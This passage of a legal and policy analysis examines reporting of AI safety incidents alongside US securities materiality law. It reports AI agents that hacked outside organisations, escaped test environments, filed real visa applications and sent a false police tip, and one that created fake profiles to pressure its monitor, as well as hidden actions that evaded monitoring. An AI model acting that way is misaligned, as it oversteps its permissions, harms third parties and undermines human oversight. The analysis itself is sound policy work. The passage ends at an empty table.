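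On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026), but it would not say when (Fortune, 2026). If OpenAI reported the incident in the spring, the EU's rule informed the regulator, but not the public. If the report arrived over that weekend in September, the researchers deserve the credit for informing the regulator. Publishing only the date of a report would let outsiders know which happened without revealing anything sensitive.

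A Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that the AI Office knew about a security incident called "RubyGems" and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed an incident report. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' hacking of other companies, while lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches.

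### OpenAI's own criteria

After the wiki incident became public, OpenAI said it needed standards for when and how to share misalignment incidents, and not only the "misalignment properties of our models", Gizmodo reports. The company was distinguishing specific events from general facts about a model. A system card can report that a model sometimes cheats on tests without mentioning that it cheated last month by writing to a stranger's website. OpenAI promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for disclosing such incidents.

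In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, which CBS News reported under the headline *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. As a reporting threshold, "unexpected or concerning" would be far broader than those in the state laws, because it requires no injury, deception of the developer or link to a catastrophe. But what counts as unexpected depends on what the developer expects. METR had already found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, so a company could come to see cheating as normal and stop disclosing it. Cheating would then meet the threshold only if staff still found it concerning despite seeing it every week.

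OpenAI used more concrete criteria to decide which third parties to notify. Duball reports that the company sent notices when its models had bypassed a third party's security controls, when they might have impaired the availability of an online service, or when misaligned behaviour had "negatively impacted" a third party's website or service. These criteria are much easier to apply than a rule that requires developers to show an increase in catastrophic risk, because an engineer can often tell from a log whether an agent got past a password.

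In Case A, the outside company would get a notice under these criteria even though the agent did no damage. Cases B and C would not qualify, because neither the weapons test nor the three hidden actions affected anyone outside the developer. The criteria work well for warning affected companies but would work less well as a general reporting threshold, because they leave out most of what a regulator would want to know about dangerous capabilities and deception.

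OpenAI also set an internal deadline for the most severe alerts about a model's behaviour. Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. Under SB 53's deception clause, by contrast, a company that cannot tell whether an event increased catastrophic risk has no clear duty to report it. The difference is partly justified, because a company can easily reverse a pause but cannot take back a disclosure. Even so, a similar rule could work for a confidential first notice to a regulator, because such a notice is a small step.

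### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's, saying that its models had hacked three outside organisations during testing. In a statement quoted by PBS, the company explained that developers test models before release because their abilities are still unknown. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, members of Congress asked whether staff at Anthropic or Irregular, a security company involved in the evaluations, had seen unusual activity before 23 July. They added that Anthropic's response to an earlier letter had not addressed the question.

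The earlier letter, also from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, describes an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute made public on 4 August. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. One reportedly tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake profiles to pressure the person monitoring it.

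Anthropic disclosed a different kind of incident in October. Hoefer recounts that a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. If Anthropic had caught and corrected the behaviour in May, it might have prevented the August filings.

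Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia Police Department in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. Police criticised what they described as a delay of roughly two months. A false tip can waste investigators' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, but that harm is far below the threshold of 50 deaths. The incident would not meet California's deception clause either, because the model misled the police rather than its developer.

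The table gives the three dates for each of the better-documented incidents. Where a source gives only the month, the gap is a range.

| Incident | Occurrence | Detection by the developer | Notification or disclosure | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | From 10 July | 19 July | 21 July, to Hugging Face and the public | 9 days to detection, then 2 days |
| Posts on the German wiki (OpenAI) | May | By 5 September at the latest | Researchers told the public on 4 September; the Commission had a report by 7 September | 14 to 18 weeks until the public knew |
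| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | By early October at the latest | Public by early October | 18 to 23 weeks for the May filings, 4 to 10 weeks for those in August |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October, to the police | 7 to 13 weeks to detection, then up to about 2 weeks |

In both cases with separate dates for detection and notification, detection took longer than notification. A strict deadline after detection would have saved the Philadelphia police two weeks at most. But in OpenAI's breach of the Medicare statistics portal in Australia, the month-long delay came after the company had discovered the breach, so a short deadline would have helped if a rule had covered it.

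### How the incidents came to light

No US law clearly required a developer to disclose any of the incidents in the table. Hugging Face announced the July breach before OpenAI knew about it, outside researchers uncovered the wiki posts, and a government institute revealed the Mythos 5 incident. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach and the six incidents in September, and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the visa applications and the false tip. Of the mandatory rules, only the EU's may have led to a report that the developer would not otherwise have made, and this is uncertain because the wiki report's date is missing.

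The October federal guidance would have covered more. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident, since the model crossed from a practice environment into a live government process without being instructed to. But the guidance appeared only after Anthropic had disclosed the applications, and following it is voluntary.

Relying on voluntary disclosure also makes it hard to compare companies. In July, KQED pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had none. Meta has since disclosed an incident, according to Mission Local. A company with many disclosures may have models that misbehave unusually often, or it may search its records more thoroughly and publish what it finds. Any official count has the same problem as long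 as the state threshold excludes nearly all incidents. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### Political and legal responses

A month after the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to also require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Mandatory monitoring would address the delay in detection, which a reporting deadline cannot do.

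An expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the same safeguards. That may be true, but it is not a strong objection to the proposal, because lawmakers could limit a monitoring duty to large developers, as SB 53 already does with some duties.

On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26*, which told a state agency to recommend changes to the state's AI laws by 16 November. One possible change, which the order could not make itself, was to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so that it would cover the recently reported ones. The definition already includes loss of control, but only when it causes death or injury, so the proposal would make sense only if it removed or weakened that condition.

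The recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, lists expanded incident reporting, independent safety testing and a power for the state to order the emergency shutdown of a model. The shutdown power would make the reporting threshold more important, because officials cannot order a shutdown in response to an incident they have not heard about. It would also make reporting riskier for companies, which might fear that a candid report of a near miss would lead to a shutdown order. The recommendations do not bind developers until the legislature acts.

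The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, separately opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October, according to Duball. The state had sued the company by mid-November. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports the state's central allegation, that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face breach.

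OpenAI has admitted some of the facts behind the claim. It said in August that it had not extended the safeguards on its released products to all of its internal evaluations, and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the breach. Its finding that the missing monitors would have caught the agents in time supports the state's account of the cause. These admissions do not establish that OpenAI broke the law, since a company can make a serious mistake without doing so. Because the state is suing over an incident that OpenAI described publicly and in detail, some other developers may conclude that it is safer to say less.

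The White House responded most directly to Anthropic's October disclosures. Its Super Intelligence Force, the task force that said developers must disclose incidents immediately, put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to alert the federal government. That process will have to define "immediately", which presumably means immediately after detection. But even after detection, OpenAI took a day to connect its security alert to Hugging Face and more than a month to publish a full account. Immediate disclosure on 19 July would have meant reporting unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, before anyone there knew that another company was involved.

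## The probability-magnitude test of materiality

SB 53 doesn't define "material", but US courts have spent decades defining it in securities law, mostly in disputes where people bought, sold or voted shares without knowing something the company knew. Some of the hardest disputes concern events that might never happen, such as a merger still under negotiation. Courts decide these by considering both how likely the event is and how large it would be. Early signs of an AI catastrophe raise a similar problem because they point to a very large event that might not happen.

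### One drill core

The probability-magnitude test comes from *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968), a mining case decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, brought the case.

In November 1963, Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled an exploratory hole near Timmins, Ontario. Its chief geologist estimated by eye that the core held 1.15% copper and 8.64% zinc over 599 feet. A chemical analysis in December gave similar figures and also found silver. Five experts, including the company's geophysicist, had never seen or heard of a comparable first hole. The company wanted to buy the surrounding land, so its president told the exploration team to keep the result secret, even from other directors. The team concealed the hole and deliberately drilled a barren core elsewhere.

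Some of the people who knew the result then bought shares. By the end of March 1964, they and others they had allegedly tipped off had increased their holdings from 1,135 shares to 8,235, plus 12,300 calls (options to buy shares at a fixed price). The share price rose from about $17 when drilling began to about $58 in mid-May, a month after the company announced at least 25 million tons of ore.

The trial judge thought that the first drill core was too "remote" from a mine to be material, and that the drilling results became material only on 9 April, after more holes had been drilled. The defendants' experts all agreed that "one drill core does not establish an ore body, much less a mine". The experts were right about the geology, but the appeals court held that the judge had applied the wrong legal standard. Whether a fact about an uncertain event is material depends on balancing the "indicated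 probability that the event will occur" against its "anticipated magnitude", considered "in light of the totality of the company activity".

The Second Circuit described the probability of a huge mine only as "more than marginal". On magnitude, it noted that the core was remarkably rich, lay close enough to the surface for cheap open-pit mining, and came from a large area of unusual readings. It put no number on either and relied heavily on the insiders' share purchases, which it called the "only truly objective evidence" of the discovery's importance. Some of the buyers had never owned the company's shares before. The court also refused to measure importance only by what a cautious investor would care about, because speculators are entitled to the same protection and are the people most likely to act on a small chance of a large gain.

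### The reasonable investor

The general definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc., et al. v. Northway, Inc* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and wanted to acquire the rest in exchange for its own securities. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document asking shareholders to approve the deal left out important facts, including some about National's influence over TSC.

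The appeals court in that case had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, since almost anything might matter to somebody. It required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important when deciding how to vote. The fact need not be capable of changing the vote, but it must carry real weight in the decision. Put another way, the Court said, disclosing the fact would have to significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

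One of the omissions shows how the total mix works. The document did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it did say that National owned 34% of the shares and had nominated five of the ten directors, so readers already knew that National had a good deal of influence. The Court would not rule that the missing detail was obviously important and left the question for a trial.

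The U.S. Supreme Court was worried about excessive reporting, much as the Frontier Model Forum is today. If the standard were too low, managers who feared being sued might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". But because managers control what the document contains, the Court said that doubts about how critical an omission was should favour the shareholders.

### The merger that Basic denied

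The U.S. Supreme Court combined the two lines of reasoning in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. In September 1976, its officers and directors began meeting and phoning representatives of Combustion Engineering about a possible merger. Over the next two years, Basic made three public statements denying that it was negotiating or knew of any development that would explain the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978, its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. People who had sold their shares after the first denial sued, arguing that the denials had kept the price down.

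Basic wanted the Court to adopt a rule that some appeals courts already used, under which merger talks became material only when the two companies had an "agreement in principle" on price and structure. Until then, a company could conceal its talks or even lie about them without violating the fraud rule.

Supporters of this rule argued that early talks often collapse, so news of them could mislead investors. The Court replied with another judge's remark that this argument "assumes that investors are nitwits", unable to understand that a merger may fall through. Supporters also said that early publicity could start a bidding war and wreck a deal. The Court did not decide whether secrecy benefits shareholders, because it thought the point was irrelevant to whether the talks were important to them. A good reason for secrecy bears on whether and when a company has a duty to disclose.

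The remaining argument was that managers can follow a clear line more easily than a standard that requires judgement. The Court agreed, but did not accept this as an excuse for omitting information that investors would consider significant. It added that any rule based on a single fact would inevitably cover too much or too little.

The appeals court in *Basic* had made the opposite error, holding that denying the talks made them material, however insignificant they had been before. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this too, because making a false statement about a trivial fact does not make the fact material.

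The Court instead adopted the test from the mining case, and all six justices who took part agreed. They also endorsed the reasoning of Judge Henry Friendly, who had applied the test to a merger in 1976. Friendly described being bought out as the most important event in a small corporation's life, "to wit, its death". News of such a merger can therefore become material earlier than news of a smaller deal, even though most mergers at that stage probably fail.

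The Court suggested judging the probability by signs of interest at the top of the company, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. The magnitude depends on facts such as the size of the two companies and how far the offer might exceed the market price. No single factor short of completing the merger is necessary or sufficient to make the talks material. The justices did not decide whether Basic's talks had been material, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

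*Basic* concerned mergers, and the Court declined in a footnote to address other uncertain information, such as earnings forecasts. Terrell (2021), in *Materiality In Review*, argues that the test should nevertheless apply to all "contingent or speculative information or events". This is the better reading, since the test originally concerned a possible mine rather than a merger.

### The test as a formula

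The opinions do not contain an equation. However, Stephen Choi, in an encyclopedia entry from NYU Law, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, describes the test as probability multiplied by magnitude. The mining case also requires a comparison with the company's other activities, and its total value is a simple stand-in for those. This gives:

**(p × M) ÷ V**

*p* is the probability of the event as it appeared at the time, *M* is how much the event would change the company's value, and *V* is the company's current value. The result is the expected change as a share of that current value.

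The figures from *Basic* can serve as an example. The shares traded at $20 at the time of the first denial, and the eventual offer was $46, a gain of $26. Nobody knew the offer price in 1977, so the calculation treats $46 as a well-informed guess.

| Chance of the merger | Expected gain per share | Gain as a share of the $20 price |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.26 | 1.3% |
| 5% | $1.30 | 6.5% |
| 10% | $2.60 | 13% |
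| 50% | $13.00 | 65% |

At a 10% chance, the merger will probably never happen, but a shareholder who knew about it would value each share at $22.60 and would be foolish to sell for $20. Even a 4% chance of the merger would be worth more to that shareholder than a new contract certain to add $1 to each share. A merger can therefore be material while it is still unlikely.

The same deal can matter much less to the buyer. In 1976, Combustion's internal plan put the price of acquiring Basic at $30 million. If a company worth $2 billion paid that much and the purchase turned out to be worthless, it would lose 1.5% of its value, *V*. A 10% chance of that loss is an expected loss of 0.15% of *V*, compared with a 13% expected gain for the target's shareholders.

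The formula also needs an adjustment for the total mix, because investors may already have guessed part of the news. Materiality depends on how far the undisclosed fact would move the estimate they already hold. By the end of 1978, Basic's shares had risen to just over $30 despite the denials. If the company was still worth $20 a share without a merger and rumours explained the whole rise, the share price implied about a 38% chance of a merger. An insider who knew that the real chance was 40% would have valued the shares at only about 40 cents more than their price. If the insider knew it was 90%, the difference would have been more than $13.

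### What the courts left open

The test's most obvious gap is that it has no fixed cut-off. Choi asks whether an event becomes material at an expected value of $1 million, $10 million or some other figure, and the opinions do not provide an answer. If the cut-off were a 5% expected change in the share price, the merger in the example would become material at a probability of just under 4%. A 10% cut-off would require a probability of nearly 8%, which might take months more of negotiation to reach.

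The Supreme Court deliberately left this open. In *Basic*, it quoted an advisory committee that had told the SEC it was "not possible to translate this into a numerical formula" and had advised the agency to keep deciding case by case. The courts also describe "balancing" probability and magnitude, which is looser than multiplying them. A jury could reasonably decide that a 1% chance of bankruptcy matters more to investors than a certain loss of 1% of the company's value, although multiplying probability by magnitude gives the same result for both.

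"Substantial likelihood" refers to the likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider the information important, not the likelihood that the merger will go through. Terrell concludes from the Court's wording that it probably means more than 50%, but notes that the Court has never given a figure. Even under that reading, a 5% chance of a merger is material if investors would almost certainly want to know about it.

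A jury, or a judge sitting without one, usually does the weighing. A court can decide the question without a trial only when the answer is so obvious that reasonable people could not disagree. By the time of trial, the merger has happened or the mine has opened, and Choi warns that jurors may overestimate how likely the event looked beforehand. The trial judge in the mining case had tried to guard against hindsight by using a conservative test of materiality. The appeals court asked what the probability was "at any given time", which is the right question but does not help jurors forget how things turned out.

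Negligence law has a similar formula with a clearer cut-off. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the attendant who should have been aboard was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of a breakaway (*P*), the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who fails to take a precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. If a precaution costing $100 would prevent a 1% chance of $50,000 in damage, the owner should take it, because the expected damage is $500. Feldman and Kim write in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that legal scholars treat the case as the first use of cost-benefit analysis to decide negligence, although Hand's version differs somewhat from the modern one.

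The Hand formula compares the expected harm with the burden of preventing it, *B*. Materiality has no equivalent of *B*, because *Basic* excluded the burden of disclosure from the test of whether information is important. That burden can still affect whether a company has to disclose the information.

### Materiality without a duty to speak

Materiality alone does not create a duty to disclose, even for a fact of overwhelming importance. Texas Gulf Sulphur had a legitimate reason to keep its discovery quiet while it bought land. Its insiders could stay silent too, as long as they did not trade in the shares or recommend them to others. *Basic* was a case about false statements, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted in a footnote that silence is not misleading "absent a duty to disclose" and that "no comment" is generally equivalent to silence. If Basic had said "no comment" all three times, the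 shareholders would have had a much weaker case, however material the talks were.

The U.S. Supreme Court took this further in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored large quantities of a fuel oil that was about 3% sulphur. In 2016, the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, effective from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018, the company announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and Macquarie's shares fell by about 41%.

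The investor that sued, Moab Partners, could point to an actual duty to disclose, because an SEC rule, Item 303, requires companies to describe "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their sales or income. The Court nevertheless held unanimously that private investors cannot use the main securities fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), to sue over a "pure omission", in which the company says nothing on the subject. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that is misleading because of what it leaves out. The Court compared a pure omission to a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to one who tells them only that he had dessert.

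The SEC could still enforce Item 303 against Macquarie for its silence. Congress has also made companies liable for pure omissions in registration statements, the documents they file before selling securities to the public. That law covers the omission of any material fact "required to be stated" in the document. The fraud rule doesn't contain those words, and the Court refused to read them into it.

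Suppose the developer in Case B, whose test suggested that a model might help novices with a weapons task, has outside investors. The result could be highly material to them, since a disaster involving the model might ruin the company. Under the fraud rule alone, the developer could still lawfully say nothing. If it announced that it had thoroughly tested the model for weapons risks but omitted the worrying result, it might have told a half-truth. Each statement a company publishes about safety is another chance to mislead, so a law that punished only misleading statements could encourage developers to publish less.

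A safety reporting law therefore needs an express duty to report, with its own trigger, recipient and deadline. Item 303 is a helpful model for reporting dangerous capability findings and misalignment observations, because it covers known uncertainties before they affect the business and collects them in regular reports, much as SB 53's summaries of internal-use risk do. Securities law also has a doctrine against "buried facts", which Terrell traces to a 1971 case where the judge wanted the more material facts to be displayed more prominently. A similar requirement would stop a developer from mentioning three hidden actions in the middle of a long account of successful monitoring.

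The law also has to penalise silence itself, as SB 53 does for the incidents it covers. Investor lawsuits would be a poor substitute even without the *Macquarie* decision, because most people a catastrophe would kill or injure own no shares in the developer. For the same reason, a law that uses the word "material" should specify who the information must be important to. A reasonable investor wants to know how an incident could affect the company's value, and a public health official how many people it could hurt.

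The reasoning in *Basic* also fits confidential reports of weapons findings, since the need for secrecy does not make a finding any less important.

Near misses also create an enforcement problem that these investors did not face. The investors eventually learned what the companies had known, because a mine opened, a merger went through or a share price collapsed. If an AI agent escapes and does no harm, later events may never reveal that the developer did not report it. A regulator would need access to the developer's records to find out. The mining case suggests checking those records for what the developer did as well as what it wrote. If a developer called a test result insignificant but restricted access to the model the next morning, the restriction would be strong evidence that its staff thought the result was significant.

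## How courts have judged uncertain events in investor cases

Since *Basic*, US courts have considered investor lawsuits over a bank merger, a cold remedy, leaks of personal data and fatal industrial accidents. Most of the rulings were on companies' requests to dismiss the case before trial, when the judge assumes the investors' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to fraud. Investors who win at this stage have shown only that the information could have been material. Companies that lose usually settle, so juries rarely decide whether it was.

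### Merger talks that depended on a new law

The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Taylor v. First Union Corp. of South Carolina* later the same year as *Basic*. First Union and Southern Bancorporation, banks in neighbouring states, had discussed merging if the law changed to allow bank mergers across state lines. The law changed, and they merged. Shareholders who had sold their Southern stock in the meantime sued because nobody had told them about the talks.

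The Fourth Circuit held that the talks were not material. When the shareholders sold, the banks had not agreed on a price or structure and still faced legal obstacles. The court described the discussions as "preliminary, contingent, and speculative" and repeated the Supreme Court's worry about burying shareholders in trivial information.

The judges did not put numbers on the probability or the magnitude, and multiplying the two might have led to a different result. If there was an even chance that the law would change and, if it did, a one in five chance of a merger, the overall chance would have been 10%, which was worth 13% of the share price in the worked example from *Basic*. The companies in *Basic* had also wanted the lack of an agreed price and structure to be decisive, and the Supreme Court had refused. *Taylor* makes more sense if the judges thought the chance was far below 10%.

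The case shows that an event can quickly seem speculative when several things must happen first. A developer with the weapons result in Case B could make a similar argument, since the model would have to be released, someone would have to want a weapon, and that person would have to succeed.

### A cold remedy and the sense of smell

*Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) is the Supreme Court's main decision on early and inconclusive safety evidence. Matrixx sold Zicam, a zinc-based cold remedy applied inside the nose, which accounted for about 70% of its sales. From 1999, medical researchers told Matrixx about patients who had lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, and one pointed the company to older research linking zinc in the nose to loss of smell. By September 2003, a doctor at the University of Colorado had seen ten of these patients and was preparing to present the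 findings at a conference. Matrixx told him he could not use its name or its products' names.

In the following months, the company raised its sales forecast. It also warned investors that product liability claims could hurt its business, without mentioning that two users had already sued. In February 2004, it called reports of a link between Zicam and smell loss "completely unfounded and misleading". A few days later, a television programme reported the doctor's findings, and the company's shares fell almost 24%.

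Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning too many to easily explain by chance. The Court unanimously disagreed. Doctors and the US drug regulator often act on weaker evidence, particularly when an injury is rare or when exposing people to it in a trial would be unethical. If they act on such evidence, a reasonable investor may want to know about it too. Terrell notes that the Court was rejecting a bright-line test, as it had in *Basic*.

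The Court also set a limit that favours companies. Some of the millions of people who take popular medicines will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence, so the mere existence of reports does not make them material. "Something more is needed", the Court wrote, and it can come from the source, content and context of the reports. In *Matrixx*, the Court pointed to reports from medical professionals, earlier research suggesting how zinc might cause the injury, and the product's dominance of the company's sales. Few consumers would also buy a remedy that only shortens a cold if they believed it might permanently destroy their sense of smell.

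Under the probability-magnitude test, even a small number of patients could matter. If losing Zicam would have cost Matrixx 70% of its value, a 10% chance of losing it represented an expected loss of 7%. On the same rough assumption, the 24% fall in the share price implies that investors raised their estimate of that chance by about 34 percentage points, although lawsuits and reputational damage probably explain some of the fall.

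Under *Matrixx*, the developer in Case B could not call its result immaterial merely because the margin of error includes zero. A court would consider who ran the test, how closely the task resembled making a real weapon, and whether other evidence supported the result, such as experts judging the model's advice sound. Case B is stronger evidence than the Zicam reports in one respect, because it compared people who had the model with people who did not.

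### Warning of a risk that has already happened

Two cases from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, concern companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had occurred.

In March 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its social network Google+ had let outside developers read users' private profile data since 2015. It fixed the flaw, which might have affected as many as 500,000 accounts. Google found no evidence of misuse, but it had kept only two weeks of the relevant records. An internal memo warned senior executives that disclosure would attract regulators and comparisons with Facebook, then in the middle of a privacy scandal. In its next two quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that the risks it had described earlier had not materially changed. A newspaper revealed the flaw in October.

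The trial court dismissed the investors' case, but the Ninth Circuit revived part of it in *In re Alphabet* (2021). It held that a warning about what might happen can mislead investors if it omits that some of it may already have happened. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the flaw before publishing the reports and that no financial harm had followed. The court thought a reasonable investor could still care, because Alphabet's business depended on users trusting it with their data. The memo also made it harder to argue that the flaw was trivial. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to settle for $350 million.

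*In re Facebook* (2023) went further because the consequences seemed even less certain when the company issued its warning. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Facebook knew by the end of 2015 that the consultancy had improperly obtained user data, and it had asked for the data to be deleted. In its annual report for 2016, the company told investors that improper access to user data "could" harm its business. News organisations revealed the scale of the problem in March 2018, and the shares fell almost 18% in a week.

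Facebook argued that its warning was about harm to its business, which had not occurred when it published the report. A divided Ninth Circuit ruled that the warning could still be misleading because the improper access had already occurred, even though nobody yet knew how much damage it would do. Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard arguments in November 2024 and dismissed the appeal two weeks later without deciding it. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands, but it does not bind courts outside that circuit. The Sixth Circuit had taken a different view in 2015 in a case about Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC, reasoning that investors read risk warnings as statements about the future.

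The Ninth Circuit's view is more convincing when the past event changes the odds of future harm. A seller who warns a buyer that the roof "could leak" has misled the buyer if it leaked last night. But if companies had to list every past event beside each warning, investors would have to read about thousands of failed phishing emails. The test should be whether knowing about the event would noticeably change an investor's estimate of the risk, which is the total-mix standard.

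If the developer in Case A told investors that its agents "could" reach outside computer systems after one already had, it would have much the same problem as Facebook. The lack of damage would help its defence but probably would not end the case. In Case C, the developer might truthfully say that it found only three hidden actions and no harm. But like Google, which had only two weeks of records, it can't rule out what it had no means of seeing.

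### Safety warnings before disasters

In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, and an independent panel later criticised how the company managed the risk of major accidents. BP repeatedly told investors that it was improving. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people. Investors then alleged that the new safety system BP had described to them did not cover rigs owned by contractors, including Deepwater Horizon. A federal judge in Texas let some of these claims proceed.

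In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused to let investors who bought shares before the explosion sue together as a class. They argued that BP had understated the risk and should pay for their losses from the explosion. The court objected that some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the real risk.

Suppose a share costs $100, investors believe there is a 0.5% chance of a blowout that would halve its price, and the company knows the chance is 2% but lies about it. The extra 1.5 percentage points of risk make the share worth 75 cents less than investors think, so the lie costs buyers 75 cents a share. If the blowout happens, each share loses $50. A company that expected to pay only 75 cents a share would have little reason to tell the truth.

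The Fifth Circuit did allow a class action by investors who bought BP shares after the explosion. These investors alleged that BP had told the public that up to 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking when its internal estimates were much higher. BP paid $175 million to settle that case and $525 million to settle similar charges from the SEC. The size of an existing leak is a fact, and its effect on the share price is much easier to measure than the effect of a slightly higher chance of an explosion.

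Massey Energy's investors had more success with a claim about risk. An explosion at the company's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners in April 2010. Federal inspectors had issued more than 500 citations and orders there in 2009, while Massey had been telling investors that its safety record was better than the industry's. Massey had published an accident rate, which investors could compare with the facts. A federal judge in West Virginia refused to dismiss the case in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million. In 2015, a criminal jury convicted the former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards but acquitted him of deceiving investors.

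Courts often dismiss cases like these by treating the company's statements as "puffery", vague optimism that no sensible investor relies on. In *ESG Securities Fraud*, the law professor James Park criticises this habit and argues that judges should instead ask whether the underlying risk was material, using the test from *Basic*. Under his proposed sliding scale, a specific promise about safety would need less proof of a material risk than a vague one. He notes that courts have seldom cited the *Basic* test outside merger cases.

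Park's main example is the Brumadinho dam in Brazil, whose collapse in 2019 killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale, the mining company that owned the dam, had calculated the probability of a collapse and knew the risk was unacceptable by international standards. Vale had also predicted 240 deaths and listed the danger in a risk matrix available to its board. It still described its dams as being in an "impeccable" state. Vale paid about $55 million to settle. Few companies will leave such good evidence of both the probability and the magnitude of a disaster.

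Park argues that a company should not be liable for fraud over a risk if it could not have produced meaningful probabilities for it, because the company knows no more than its investors about a risk that really is unknowable. He admits that some companies might avoid calculating risks to escape liability, but thinks pressure from investors and regulators makes this unrealistic. His argument is less reassuring for AI, because a developer with no credible estimate of the chance of a catastrophe may still know that its model hid three actions last month. Investors don't know this, so the developer has an information advantage even if neither side can turn the event into a probability.

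### Rules that screen on probability first

Two other US disclosure rules, unlike the probability-magnitude test, start with probability and can exclude an event before anyone considers its size.

The first is the SEC's Item 303, the rule on known trends and uncertainties at issue in *Macquarie*. In 1989, the SEC told managers to apply it in two steps. They first ask whether a known uncertainty is reasonably likely to occur. If it is not, they need not disclose it. If they cannot tell, they must assume that it will occur and disclose it unless they determine that a material effect on the company is not reasonably likely. The SEC expressly said that the *Basic* test does not apply to this rule, and later explained that "reasonably likely" is a lower standard than "more likely than not".

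In one example from the instructions, the environmental regulator has named a company as potentially responsible for cleaning up three hazardous waste sites. The company is still investigating and does not know how much the work will cost, whether others will share the bill or whether its insurance will pay. Because it cannot rule out a material effect, it must tell investors now.

This instruction counts a company's ignorance against it, which suits safety incidents well. It would favour disclosure where SB 53's deception clause leaves the duty unclear. Its weakness is that managers who are confident a disaster will not happen can stop at the first step. The SEC requires their judgement to be objectively reasonable when they make it, but it is hard to prove that they were unreasonable about something that has never happened.

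The second rule, in US accounting standards, applies to loss contingencies, which are existing situations that may lead to a loss, such as a lawsuit. A company must record a loss in its accounts if the loss is "probable" and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. If the loss is only "reasonably possible", the company describes it in a note. If the chance is "remote", which the standard defines as slight, the company can generally leave the loss out, however large it would be. Guarantees of other people's debts are an exception.

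In 2008, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes U.S. accounting standards, proposed requiring companies to disclose some remote losses if they could have a severe effect. Companies and their lawyers objected, partly because the disclosures could help their opponents in court, and the board abandoned the project in 2012.

The table compares the three approaches for a company worth $100 billion. The first two risks have the same expected loss of $2 billion.

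| Risk | Probability-magnitude test | SEC rule for known uncertainties | Accounting rule for loss contingencies |
|---|---|---|---|
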